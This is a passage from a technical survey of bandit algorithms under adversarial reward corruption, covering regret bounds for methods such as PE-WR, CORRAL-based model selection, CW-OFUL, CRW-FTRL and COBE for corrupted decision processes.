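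A learner with logarithmic regret fares worse. A budget of order log T is enough to force linear regret, but when C = log T, any fixed power of C is only a power of log T. No bound of the form (log T)^a + C^β can therefore hold, however large β is, and multiplying the two terms instead of adding them doesn't help. The argument requires T to be large enough for the chosen β, since (log T)^6 still exceeds T at a million rounds. Some logarithmic learners fail with an even smaller budget. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024) shows that an attack on Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw, can need as little corruption as the √(log T) attack on UCB.

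BARBAR's regret bound combines a squared logarithm with a corruption term of KC∞, even though the algorithm doesn't know the budget. It avoids the limits only because its adversary is weak.

### PE-WR assumes less corruption as time goes on

Wang and colleagues reach the C² term with PE-WR, short for "phase elimination with wide confidence radius". It works in phases:

1. Pull every remaining arm equally often during the phase.
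2. Drop arms by SE-WR's elimination rule, using the budget assumed for this phase.
3. Double the length of the phase, halve the assumed budget and start again.

The assumed budget falls over time, even though the adversary has had longer to introduce corruption, because early mistakes do the most harm. Early phases are short, so each arm gets few pulls and a little corruption shifts its average a long way. An arm wrongly dropped then is never tried again. Assuming a high budget early prevents such mistakes and does little harm, because the phases are short. In later, longer phases, the same amount of corruption barely moves an average.

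To see where the order KC² comes from, suppose that the algorithm assumes a corruption budget of T/L in a phase of L rounds, and that the total corruption in that phase is c.

1. The best remaining arm survives if c is at most 2T/L, for the same reason that SE-WR tolerates twice its assumed budget.
2. If c is larger, the learner may drop that arm. But it keeps the arm with the highest average, and each arm had at least L/K pulls, so corruption can have misrepresented the difference between the two by at most Kc/L. The survivor's true mean is therefore at most Kc/L below that of the dropped arm.
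3. This loss continues for at most T rounds, for a total of KcT/L. A wrong drop requires c to exceed 2T/L, so T/L is less than c/2 and the total is less than Kc²/2.
4. The adversary may cause wrong drops in several phases. The squares of its spending in each phase add up to at most C², so all these losses together come to at most KC²/2.

PE-WR therefore never brings the best arm back, unlike BARBAR. The assumed budget limits the damage, even when it is too low, because it stops the adversary from replacing the best arm with a much worse one with only a little corruption.

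Corruption can also keep an inferior arm on the list for another phase, which adds regret of order KC in total. On clean data, the widened intervals add regret of order √(KT). This is because phases shorter than √(KT) rounds total at most about twice that many rounds, and in a longer phase of L rounds, the assumed budget adds regret of order at most KT/L, which halves each time L doubles. Including the usual regret from random noise, the total bound is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

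In the ten-arm example, KC² reaches 100,000, the maximum possible regret, at C = 100, so the formula guarantees nothing for larger C. When the budget is known, SE-WR's corruption term is KC, which is 1,000 at C = 100.

The method is more robust than the formula suggests. The table uses the schedule above (phases of 10, 20, 40 rounds and so on) and SE-WR's chance radius. It assumes that, without corruption, the averages would stay close to the true means.

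| Rounds in phase | Pulls per arm | Assumed budget | Lead needed to drop an arm | Corruption that removes the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 512 | 195 | 1.23 (impossible) | – |
| 10,240 | 1,024 | 98 | 0.52 | 640 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 24 | 0.18 | 1,140 |
| 163,840 | 16,384 | 6 | 0.08 | 3,010 |

The best time for the adversary to attack is the phase of 10,240 rounds, where it needs about 640 units. Without an attack, the inferior arms trail by 0.1, so the learner first drops them at the end of the phase of 163,840 rounds. By then it has played all ten arms equally for about 328,000 rounds, and its regret is about 29,500, compared with 10,200 for plain elimination.

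### Letting the learner choose among assumed budgets

Another approach, called model selection, runs several copies of a known-budget method, each with a different assumed budget, and learns which copy to use. Wang and colleagues use about log₂ T copies of SE-WR-Stop, or 20 for a million rounds, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. One copy's assumed budget is at least C but less than 2C, unless C is below 2, in which case the first copy's budget is large enough. A second learner, called the master, treats the copies as its arms.

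The master can be EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3 that gives every copy at least a fixed probability, or CORRAL, from *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016). With M copies, CORRAL works as follows:

1. Each copy proposes an arm. The master draws one copy at random, plays its arm and observes the result.
2. It estimates the copies' losses by importance weighting and updates their probabilities, then mixes in a little uniform choice so that no probability falls below 1/(TM).
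3. When a copy's probability drops below half of its value at the last adjustment, the master raises the learning rate for that copy, by about 7.5 per cent when T is a million. A neglected copy can then recover faster if its results improve.

CORRAL in this form also sends importance-weighted losses to the copies, which would require a new analysis of each copy's confidence intervals. In *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020) instead send the original rewards, and only to the copy that played. They also "smooth" each copy by alternating its next decision with a replay of an earlier one. Smoothing makes the copy's expected loss per turn fall steadily, so the master can judge the copy by its recent results.

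A copy that rarely gets a turn learns slowly. If the right copy has probability p, it makes about pT decisions, and the analysis counts each as if the copy had repeated it for 1/p rounds. A copy whose regret over n rounds is c√n then contributes

(1/p) × c√(pT) = c√(T/p).

The bounds for the two masters differ in how they handle this factor of 1/√p.

EXP3.P prevents p from becoming too small, but its forced exploration adds regret of order pT. The master can't use c to choose p because c depends on the unknown C. Setting p = T^(−1/3) makes both pT and √(T/p) equal to T^(2/3), and the regret is of order c·T^(2/3).

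CORRAL instead relies on its rising learning rates, which reduce its own regret by order 1/(pη), apart from logarithms, where η is the initial learning rate. This reduction grows as p shrinks and offsets the growth in c√(T/p), so the difference c√(T/p) − 1/(pη) is at most of order c²ηT. The master's remaining regret is of order 1/η + ηT. Without knowing c, the natural choice is η = 1/√T, which gives total regret of order c²√T. A master that knew c would choose η = 1/(c√T) and get c√T, the same order as the best copy alone. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) note in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that the original CORRAL theorem doesn't apply when C is unknown, because its learning rate depends on the best copy's regret, which depends on C.

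These formulas explain why the second version of SE-WR-Stop is useful here. Its regret of √(KT(log T + C)) has the form c√T, with c of order √(KC) up to logarithms. Inserting this value gives

- √(KC)·T^(2/3) with EXP3.P, and
- KC√T with CORRAL.

The theorem in Wang and colleagues' paper swaps these bounds between the masters, but the results of Pacchiano and colleagues confirm the order given here. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, use the same two masters for bandits with a continuum of arms whose mean rewards vary gradually. Setting the dimension of the set of arms to zero in their formulas gives a dependence on C and T of √C·T^(2/3) for EXP3.P and C√T for CORRAL.

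Both masters choose at random and use importance weighting, a combination that a strong adversary can exploit. A rough calculation suggests that the bounds still hold. With EXP3.P, a unit of corruption shifts the estimate for a copy by at most about T^(1/3), so the total shift is at most about C·T^(1/3). This is smaller than √C·T^(2/3) until C reaches T^(2/3), when the guarantee becomes vacuous. With CORRAL, the shift is at most C/p, and the compensating gain of order √T/p offsets it as long as C is below √T, up to logarithmic factors. Above √T, the CORRAL bound exceeds T, so it is vacuous too.

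Model selection also loses logarithmic regret. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no master can in general guarantee regret below order √T, even if one of its copies has regret of order log T. Their proof doesn't involve an adversary, so the attack theorem is not the only obstacle.

The smoothing also adds computation in every round. Kang and colleagues therefore offer a simpler method that divides the game into batches, runs one copy throughout each batch and restarts it afterwards. It uses EXP3.P only to choose the copy for the next batch. At dimension zero, the method's bound is of order T^(3/4) + C·T^(2/3), which is worse than the other two bounds but holds with high probability, not just on average.

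In simulations of 50,000 to 60,000 rounds, with budgets of 3,000 and 4,500, this batch method's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds under two attacks by a strong adversary. The standard method for such bandits has no protection against corruption, and its regret grew linearly. A multi-layer method that Kang and colleagues had designed for weak adversaries performed best. Both attacks followed fixed rules, such as lowering the rewards of all near-optimal arms half of the time, and neither tried to identify and target the slower layers. The simulations therefore show that hidden layers can withstand a crude strong adversary, but they don't test the worst one.

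### Which bound is smallest

To compare the bounds, write C = T^b and ignore K, constants and logarithms. Each bound is then a power of T, and an exponent of 1 or more means that it guarantees nothing. The exponents are the larger of 1/2 and 2b for PE-WR, 1/2 + b for CORRAL and 2/3 + b/2 for EXP3.P. (A remark in Wang and colleagues' paper misprints the two multiplicative formulas, so these exponents come from the theorems.)

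| b | PE-WR | CORRAL | EXP3.P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4/9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2/3 | 1 (trivial) | 1 (trivial) | 1 |

CORRAL's bound is smaller than EXP3.P's for b below 1/3, where 1/2 + b equals 2/3 + b/2. PE-WR's is smaller than EXP3.P's for b below 4/9, where 2b equals 2/3 + b/2. CORRAL never has the smallest bound of the three. For budgets between √T and T^(2/3), only EXP3.P guarantees sublinear regret. The exponent limits imply that it can cover this range only with regret of T^(2/3) on clean data.

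The number of arms makes model selection look worse at realistic sizes. In the ten-arm example, √(KC)·T^(2/3) and KC√T both equal 100,000 at C = 10. PE-WR's formula gives about 4,200 in the same case, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A fixed tolerance does as well

Instead of adapting to C, the learner can decide in advance how much corruption to tolerate. For linear rewards, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* sets the assumed budget to √T, which keeps regret at order d√T, up to logarithms, for every corruption level up to √T. The guarantee fails above that level, as it must for any learner with near-optimal clean regret. According to the paper, a learner with higher clean regret, such as T^0.75, might still have sublinear regret when corruption exceeds √T.

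For ordinary bandits, the corresponding choice is to run SE-WR with its default budget of √(T/K). Regret then stays at order √(KT log T) for corruption C up to that budget, with no C² term. When C is larger, KC² exceeds T, so PE-WR's bound is vacuous too. PE-WR's guarantee is therefore never better than this default's, and it is worse for moderate corruption.

The same holds in the running example. SE-WR at its default budget of 316 loses 20,000 on clean data and fails at 1,060 units of corruption, while the PE-WR schedule above loses 29,500 and fails at 640. Even with all constants included, SE-WR guarantees regret of at most about 61,400 for any corruption up to 316.

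SE-WR can also match the wider range of corruption that EXP3.P tolerates, if its assumed budget is T^(2/3)/K. Its regret is then of order T^(2/3) for corruption up to that budget, provided K is small enough that √(KT) does not dominate. The EXP3.P bound is √(KC) times as large and reaches T when C reaches the same budget. More generally, an assumed budget of T^α/K gives clean regret of order T^α, and by the attack theorem, a learner with such clean regret can't tolerate corruption of more than order T^α. Trying to discover C during the game has not produced a better worst-case guarantee than choosing α beforehand. It could still help against adversaries that are not the worst possible, but the bounds don't measure that.

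Some work changes the goal or the assumptions instead. Zuo measures two defences by their competitive ratio, the share of the best achievable reward that the learner secures, and brings this ratio as close to 1 as desired. In the ten-arm example, a ratio of 0.99 would mean a regret of about 6,000 after a million rounds, though the regret would keep growing in proportion to T. Wang and colleagues cite work by Rangi and colleagues that assumes the learner can verify rewards. This extra assumption makes sublinear regret possible again. An advertising platform could verify rewards if it could confirm some clicks through a channel that the adversary does not control.

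### How much the adversary's view changes the price

Against a weak adversary, a learner that doesn't know the budget can do almost as well as one that does. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, point out that BARBAT's corruption term matches the lower bound, which applies even to learners that know the budget. Against a strong adversary, a learner that doesn't know the budget has to give up logarithmic regret on easy bandits, in addition to incurring the factor K.

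The table leaves out constants. Sums run over the inferior arms, and "clean regret" means a learner's regret when C = 0.

| Adversary | Budget | Regret that a learner can guarantee | What no learner can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Known | Sum of (log T)/Δ, plus C∞ (Tsallis-INF, on average; it does not use the budget) | Order C∞ on some bandit |
| Weak | Unknown | The same; BARBAT has an extra logarithm | Order C∞ on some bandit |
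| Strong | Known | Sum of (log T)/Δ, plus KC; or √(KT log T) + KC if gaps may be tiny (SE-WR) | Order KC on some bandit |
| Strong | Unknown | √(KT log T) if C is at most √(T/K), otherwise T (SE-WR with a fixed tolerance); or √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms (PE-WR) | Regret of order T once C reaches the order of the learner's clean regret |

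## Linear rewards: confidence regions, weighting and robust estimates

When arms are unrelated, a strong adversary forces regret of order KC. For a platform with 10,000 ads and a budget of C = 100, KC is a million, as large as the number of rounds in the running example. But ads have features, such as topic, length and price, so the clicks on one ad help to predict the clicks on another. In the linear bandit introduced earlier, an action with a vector x of d features has mean reward θ·x, where θ is the vector of unknown weights. The best methods for linear rewards replace KC by dC, which is 1,000 for ten features. However, because the predictions share data across ads, an adversary that hides one ad's clicks also distorts the predictions for similar ads.

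### How far one false reward moves the estimate

The learner usually estimates θ by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a small penalty, λ times the squared length of θ, which keeps the weights from getting too large. Let Σ be λI plus the sum of xxᵀ over all past plays, where I is the identity matrix. The estimate is then Σ⁻¹ times the sum of each observed reward multiplied by its x. If the adversary adds c to the reward from one play of x, the estimate moves by c·Σ⁻¹x.

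Suppose there are two features and λ = 1, and the learner has played the action (1, 0) 9,999 times and the action (0, 1) 24 times. Σ is then diagonal, with entries 10,000 and 25. If the adversary changes one reward for the first action by 1, the first weight moves by 0.0001. The same change to a reward for the second action moves the second weight by 0.04, which is 400 times as much, because the learner has rarely explored that direction.

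The same matrix gives the confidence region, an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂ that contains every θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

In the example, the ellipsoid extends β/100 either way along the first axis and β/5 along the second. For any action x, u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) measures how uncertain the learner is about x. If the true θ lies in the ellipsoid, the prediction for x is wrong by at most β·u(x). OFUL, the linear counterpart of UCB, plays the action with the highest value of θ̂·x + β·u(x). Without corruption, a radius β of order √d is enough, up to logarithms, and regret is of order d√T.

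A false reward c on action x moves the centre of the ellipsoid by |c|·u(x), in the same units as β. If action vectors have length at most 1, u(x) is at most 1/√λ, so the simplest fix is to add C/√λ to β. But this adds a term of order C√(dT) to the regret bound, because regret is at most about β times the sum of the uncertainties of the actions played, and that sum can be of order √(dT). *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* traces the multiplicative corruption terms of earlier methods to this step, which enlarges β as if every false reward fell in a direction the learner had never explored.

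### Exploring all directions evenly

Bogunovic and colleagues avoided the problem with robust phased elimination, which keeps every direction well explored. It applies when the learner chooses from the same finite list of actions in every round. In each phase, the learner plays the remaining actions in fixed proportions given by a G-optimal design. If G is the average of xxᵀ in these proportions, then xᵀG⁻¹x is at most d for every remaining action, including those the design leaves out. After m rounds, u(x) is therefore at most √(d/m) for all of them, which is 0.01 with ten features and 100,000 rounds.

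A false reward c on action b moves the prediction for action a by |c|·aᵀΣ⁻¹b, which is at most |c|·u(a)·u(b) ≤ |c|d/m, so the whole budget C can move a prediction by at most dC/m. The learner then proceeds as SE-WR does. It adds dC/m to the width needed to cover random noise, which is of order √(d log(KT)/m), and at the end of the phase it drops every action whose prediction is more than two widths below the best prediction. The remaining actions have gaps of at most four widths. The next phase lasts 2m rounds, so corruption adds at most 8dC to its regret, however long the phase is, and there are order log T phases.

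This calculation gives a corruption term of dC, up to logarithms. Bogunovic and colleagues published a slightly weaker bound, √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C, and Liu and colleagues later proved a bound with the dC term for a closely related method.

No learner can guarantee regret of lower order than dC against a strong adversary. Suppose there are d actions, each a vector with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. Playing one action reveals nothing about the others, so this linear bandit is an ordinary bandit with d arms. The adversary described earlier for K arms, which hides the only arm that gives a reward, therefore forces regret of order dC.

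The method relies on playing the same actions many times. A platform that chooses ads for individual visitors often can't do this, because the features depend on the visitor as well as the ad. In this contextual version of the problem, the set of available actions changes every round and may be infinite.

Bogunovic and colleagues also analysed a learner that never explores deliberately and always plays the action with the highest predicted reward. If the contexts vary enough at random, its regret in the contextual problem is of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, without knowledge of C. Here λ₀ measures how much the contexts vary in the direction where they vary least. The changing contexts make the learner observe every direction, so a strong adversary can't stop it from learning about one by corrupting a few rewards, and the usual limits for unknown budgets don't apply. The corruption term is still at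 least dC, because λ₀ can't exceed 1/d when action vectors have length at most 1.

### Giving uncertain observations less weight

CW-OFUL, the method that *Nearly Optimal Algorithms* proposes, needs no assumption about how contexts vary. It runs OFUL with weighted least squares, and the weight of each observation depends on how uncertain the learner was about the action when it played it:

w = min{1, α/u(x)}.

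Observations with uncertainty up to α have weight w = 1, and the others have smaller weights. Σ becomes λI plus the sum of w·xxᵀ. In the two-feature example with α = 0.05, an observation of the first action has uncertainty 0.01 and weight 1. An observation of the second has uncertainty 0.2 and weight 0.25, so a false reward of 1 moves the centre of the ellipsoid by about 0.05 instead of 0.2.

This is the reverse of importance weighting, which scales up the rewards of rarely played actions. CW-OFUL can scale them down because all genuine rewards come from the same θ. As long as the weights don't depend on the rewards, they change how quickly the learner finds θ but don't lead it to a different value.

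The bound follows in four steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. A false reward c moves the centre by at most w·u(x)·|c|, which is at most α|c|. Later observations can only reduce u(x), so the limit continues to hold. The whole budget moves the centre by at most αC.
2. With α = √d/C, this shift is at most √d, the same order as the shift that chance can cause. The learner can therefore keep β at order √d.
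3. Rounds with full weight add regret of order d√T, as they do without corruption.
4. In the other rounds, w = α/u(x), so u(x) equals w·u(x)²/α. Each observation multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + w·u(x)², and the determinant can grow only to about T^d, so the sum of w·u(x)² is of order d log T. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to order d/α, or √d·C. Multiplying by β gives dC.

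The total is d√T + dC, which matches the lower bounds for both terms. Lowering α protects the estimate better but slows learning in unexplored directions, and setting α to √d/C balances the two. An earlier method by Wei, Dann and Zimmert also had an additive corruption term, but its bound was d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞. It also had to search a confidence region so irregular that no efficient search method is known. CW-OFUL updates a matrix and a vector after each round.

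When the budget is unknown, the learner uses the fixed tolerance of √T discussed earlier, so α is √(d/T) and regret stays at order d√T for corruption up to √T. This makes the weighting very cautious. With d = 10 and a million rounds, α is about 0.003, and even an action played in every round reaches full weight only after about 200,000 rounds, because its uncertainty is above α until then.

### Why hiding the draw saves a factor of √d

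Liu and colleagues get their √d·C∞ term against a weak adversary by drawing each action at random from the G-optimal design, a method they call randomised phased elimination. Changing the reward for action b by c moves the prediction for action a by c·aᵀG⁻¹b/m. The multiplier aᵀG⁻¹b can be as large as d for some draws, but its root mean square over the design is at most √d. A strong adversary can wait for draws with a large multiplier, but a weak one must choose its changes for every possible action before the draw, so each unit of corruption moves the prediction by at most √d/m on average.

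How much either adversary gains depends on the actions. With d orthogonal actions, the multiplier is d if the learner draws a itself and zero otherwise, so each unit of strong corruption counts d times, while a unit of weak corruption counts once on average. A weak adversary does better when many actions overlap. If d = 100 and the actions are all vectors with entries of 0.1 or −0.1, the multiplier is typically around 10 or −10. By raising the rewards of actions with a positive multiplier and lowering the others, the adversary gains about 8 per unit of weak corruption.

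That a weak adversary can force regret of order √d·C∞, up to logarithms, follows from work by Lattimore and colleagues (2020), which Liu and colleagues cite. A version without random noise shows how:

1. In 10,000 dimensions, there are a million vectors of length 1 such that the product a·b of any two is between −0.08 and 0.08. Let these be the actions.
2. Let θ equal one of them, chosen at random. That action pays 1, and every other action pays between −0.08 and 0.08.
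3. The adversary reports 0 for every action except the best one. This costs it at most 0.08 per round, and it never touches the best action's reward.
4. The learner sees only zeros until it happens to play the best action. After 500,000 rounds, it has had at most an even chance of doing so.

In at least half of all cases, regret is then at least 460,000, while C∞ is at most 40,000. Without the adversary, the learner could have played 10,000 suitable actions and solved for θ. The adversary erases the small rewards, which carry the information that makes a linear bandit easier than searching a million separate arms.

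The extra √d in the strong adversary's bound also depends on how the adversary distributes corruption across rounds. Liu and colleagues point out that some deterministic methods have a corruption term of √d·√(T·Σcₜ²), where cₜ is the amount of corruption in round t. If every round has the same amount, this term equals √d·C, even for a strong adversary. To force regret of order dC, the adversary has to concentrate its corruption on particular rounds, as it does when it hides the only arm that gives a reward.

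Randomised phased elimination works only with a fixed list of actions. For the contextual problem, the best known upper bound has a dC∞ term, while the best known lower bound has a √d·C∞ term. Liu and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

### When the rewards are only roughly linear

A bound in terms of C is also useful when nobody is attacking. Real rewards are seldom exactly linear, and their deviations from a linear model look like corruption to a learner that assumes linearity. Liu and colleagues study deviations that are at most ρ times each action's gap, so the linear model fits good actions well but may fit bad ones poorly. For example, a platform's model might be accurate for the ads it usually shows but crude for the rest.

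The deviations the learner meets then add up to at most ρ times its regret R. Putting this in place of C gives

R ≤ d√T + dρR,

up to constants and logarithms. If dρ is at most 1/2, R is at most 2d√T, so the deviations no more than double the bound. The learner doesn't have to know ρ, because assuming a budget of order √T is enough. The argument works only with C, because C∞ would count the worst-fitting action in every round and grow in proportion to T.

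Liu and colleagues also give a specialised method that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d instead of 1/d. For d = 100, that is roughly a tenth of the gap instead of a hundredth. They show that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T when ρ is above 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This refutes an earlier conjecture that a constant ρ could be tolerated in any dimension.

### True weights that change every round

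In an adversarial linear bandit, an opponent may choose a new θ in every round, based on the history. The learner competes with the best fixed action on the true rewards, while a strong adversary falsifies the rewards the learner observes. Elimination no longer works, because an action with low rewards so far may have high rewards later. Weighted least squares also fails, because no single θ fits the data. Learners for this problem choose actions at random and use importance weighting, which multiplies each reward the adversary falsifies by 1/p, where p is the probability of choosing that action.

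Liu and colleagues limited this amplification by discarding draws whose uncertainty was too high. Their method has regret of order √(d³T) + dC. The first term is √d times as large as it would be without corruption, because the method works in a space of about d² dimensions. They left open whether d√T + dC was possible.

Di and Gu answered yes with CRW-FTRL. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", the family to which EXP3 and Tsallis-INF belong. In each round, such a learner chooses the probabilities that maximise its estimated total reward minus a penalty, which keeps the probabilities spread out. CRW-FTRL also gives each action i a radius rᵢ, which is at least 1 and never decreases:

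1. The learner draws action j with probability pⱼ and observes a reward y. It estimates the reward of every action i as y·xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ/rⱼ, where G is the sum of pₗ·xₗxₗᵀ/rₗ over all actions l. If y is genuine, the estimate is right on average.
2. The learner keeps the radii large enough that xᵢᵀG⁻¹xᵢ never exceeds rᵢ². The multiplier of y is then at most rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew. (A further correction, which ensures that a false reward counts only once in the learner's own average, raises this limit to 3rᵢ.)
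3. The adversary can therefore shift the total estimate for action i by at most 3C·rᵢ.
4. The learner adds a bonus of α·rᵢ to this total, with α equal to 3C plus an allowance for chance. Corruption can then no longer make a good action look worse than it is.

In an ordinary bandit, the condition in step 2 requires each radius to be at least 1/p, so a false reward can still move a rarely played arm's estimate as far as it does in EXP3. Unlike EXP3, this learner has an upper limit on the shift and compensates for it, much as SE-WR does by widening its confidence intervals.

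Although the radius of a rare action may be huge, the bonus adds to the regret bound only when a radius grows, and the amount added is the increase multiplied by the probability of playing that action. With d separate arms and radii of about 1/p, each doubling of a radius adds at most about α. A minimum probability of order 1/(KT) limits each radius to order log(KT) doublings, so the total added is of order αd, up to logarithms, and the part due to corruption is dC. For linear actions, Di and Gu choose the radii and probabilities together by solving an optimisation problem that penalises large radii and enforces the condition in step 2.

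With K actions, CRW-FTRL has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. It chooses actions at random and still withstands an adversary that sees every draw, so random choice was not what made earlier learners vulnerable to corruption. Those learners did not account for how much a known corruption budget could distort their estimates, and they relied on hidden draws to limit that distortion.

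According to Di and Gu, Yang and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner can withstand a strong adversary in an ordinary bandit whose genuine rewards an opponent fixes in advance. Their bound for a known budget is √(KT log K) + KC log T. Applied to K separate arms, CRW-FTRL has a bound of the same order up to logarithms, which also holds when the opponent chooses the genuine rewards in response to the learner's past actions.

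The table compares the bounds, leaving out logarithms other than log K. Every method in it takes the corruption budget as an input.

| Method | True weights | Regret | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust phased elimination | fixed | √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C | fixed, finite list of actions |
| CW-OFUL | fixed | d√T + dC | none beyond the budget |
| Randomised phased elimination (Liu and colleagues) | fixed | d√T + √d·C∞, or d√T + dC | fixed, finite list of actions |
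| FTRL with a growing bonus (Liu and colleagues) | changing | d√T + √d·C∞ | may be slow to compute |
| Discarding uncertain draws (Liu and colleagues) | changing | √(d³T) + dC | probably not computable in polynomial time |
| Faster variant (Liu and colleagues) | changing | d³√T + d^(5/2)·C | large powers of d |
| CRW-FTRL (Di and Gu) | changing | √(dT log K) + dC | no efficient solver with a guarantee |

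Di and Gu handle an infinite set of actions by running CRW-FTRL on a fine grid, which gives a regret bound of d√T + dC. This settles what regret is achievable, but not how to achieve it efficiently. With ten features and a million rounds, the grid could need about 10⁶³ points. Even with few actions, each round requires solving an optimisation problem for which Di and Gu have no efficient method with a guarantee.

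The constants are large as well. In the ten-arm example, with a failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem's bound on regret is about 1.7 million even without corruption, although regret can't exceed 100,000. Each unit of corruption adds about 1,000 to the bound, compared with about ten in the simplified formula.

Di and Gu state that two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core design and main proof strategy and carried out the detailed derivations, while the two researchers guided the work and audited the proofs. The paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

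### Noise with extreme values

All of these bounds assume that genuine rewards rarely stray far from their means. Purchases or financial returns can vary far more, and a genuine but extreme reward may then distort least squares as badly as a false one. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise with infinite variance. It requires only that the average of |noise|^(1+s) is finite for some s above 0 and up to 1, where s = 1 is the case of finite variance.

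Their learner replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This limits how much any single observation can change the estimate. The Huber loss alone would not stop an adversary, which can report plausible rewards for an action the learner rarely plays. The learner also divides each error by a scale that grows with the assumed budget and the action's uncertainty. In the quadratic range, this gives each observation a weight of about √d/(C·u(x)), the same weight as in CW-OFUL.

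For C of at least 1, regret is of order

d·T^(1/(1+s)) + d·C·T^((1−s)/(2(1+s))),

up to logarithms. With s = 1 this is d√T + dC. With s = 1/2 the first term grows as T^(2/3), and the corruption term has a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 at a million rounds. Tani and Futami call the bound additive, as it is in form, but each unit of corruption costs more as the game gets longer. The reason is that erratic noise requires a larger confidence radius β, and the cost of down-weighting observations, as in step 4 of the argument for CW-OFUL, is proportional to β.

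An earlier method by Yu and colleagues (2025) handled corruption together with finite-variance noise, but it refit all past data every round. Tani and Futami update the estimate using only the latest observation, so the work per round doesn't grow. They also claim sublinear regret when the budget is unknown. The attack theorem implies that this can hold only if C is of lower order than the learner's clean regret.

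### One method for fixed and changing weights

A learner may not know whether the true weights are fixed or changing. Tsallis-INF handles both cases in ordinary bandits, with regret of order log T in the first and √T in the second. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) aims to handle both in linear bandits. There, an action with low reward may still be very informative, and a few plays of it can replace many plays of nearly optimal actions. The least regret a learner can incur while gathering enough information is c*·log T, where c* depends on the actions and on θ. This can be much smaller than the usual (log T)/Δ.

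For a finite list of K actions, Zhao and Tan's method has regret of order √(dT log K) when the weights change arbitrarily. When they are fixed apart from some corruption, regret is of order

c*·log K·log T + √(C∞·d·log K)/Δ^(129/256),

plus a term that depends on neither T nor the corruption. Here the adversary changes the weights themselves before the learner acts, so a weak adversary is enough to describe it, and its changes to the rewards must be linear in the features. Regret counts the losses after these changes, which is why a square root is possible. As in Ito's analysis, regret on the clean losses may be larger by up to 2C∞.

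Zhao and Tan prove that c* cannot, in general, also replace the power of 1/Δ in the corruption term. On some bandits with a constant c*, every learner has regret of at least order √(C∞/Δ) under some corruption, as long as this quantity is below √T. A rough calculation gives the same form. With a budget of C∞, the adversary can make changes of size Δ in C∞/Δ rounds, and regret of order √n is typical over n rounds in which it can disguise which action is best. The exponent 129/256 is so close to 1/2 that at a gap of 0.01 the upper and lower bounds differ by less than 2 per cent in their dependence on the gap.

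With infinitely many actions, there may be no smallest gap. Zhao and Tan obtain a corruption term of order √C∞·log C∞ if every action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. Without that condition, the square root can fail even in two dimensions, where they construct a bandit on which a corruption of √T forces regret of order C∞^(2/3) on every learner. Near the best action, the gaps in this bandit shrink faster than the distances, so a small change to the weights can make a different action optimal.

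## Optimistic and model-selection methods for corrupted decision processes

Against a weak adversary, a bandit learner that does not know the budget can keep its regret to order √T + C∞. Wei and colleagues were the first to reach this order in tabular MDPs where the adversary falsifies both rewards and transitions. Among earlier methods for an unknown budget, some had a regret term of order C∞², and others multiplied the corruption by a power of T. Wei and colleagues run several copies of a known-budget learner, each assuming a different budget, as the master algorithms EXP3.P and CORRAL do, and add a test that detects when the smallest assumed budget is too low.

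### A copy for each assumed budget

Each copy is a variant of UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). UCBVI estimates transition probabilities from observed transitions. It then works backwards from the last step to compute the value of each action in each state, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried there. Like UCB, it explores through optimism, by following the policy with the highest resulting value.

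Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues designed the variant for a known budget θ. After n visits to a state-action pair, it enlarges the bonus by an amount proportional to θ/n. These additions sum to about θ log n over the n visits. With S states and A actions, the assumed budget therefore adds order SAθ to the regret, ignoring logarithms and powers of H.

The central routine, BASIC, works as follows:

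1. Copy i assumes that total corruption is at most 2^i. Before each episode, the learner draws one copy at random, copy i with probability αᵢ, and only that copy plays and learns.
2. Since copy i plays in a share αᵢ of the episodes, it receives only about that share of a weak adversary's corruption. Its bonus therefore has to allow for about αᵢ·2^i, not 2^i.
3. The learner divides each copy's total reward by αᵢ, which estimates what the copy would have earned by playing every episode.
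4. It compares these estimates in pairs. A copy with a lower assumed budget may trail one with a higher assumed budget by its own permitted regret, plus an allowance for chance and corruption. If it trails by more, BASIC stops.

With high probability, BASIC never stops while the smallest assumed budget is large enough. When it does stop, the learner drops the copy with that budget and restarts with the remaining copies. Wei and colleagues call the complete procedure COBE.

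COBE runs the copy with the smallest assumed budget with probability just over 1/2, and those with larger budgets with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The product of probability and budget, αᵢ·2^i, is then about the same for every copy, so the copies have similar bonuses and differ mainly in how often COBE runs them. The smallest assumed budget is about √T because regret of that order is unavoidable.

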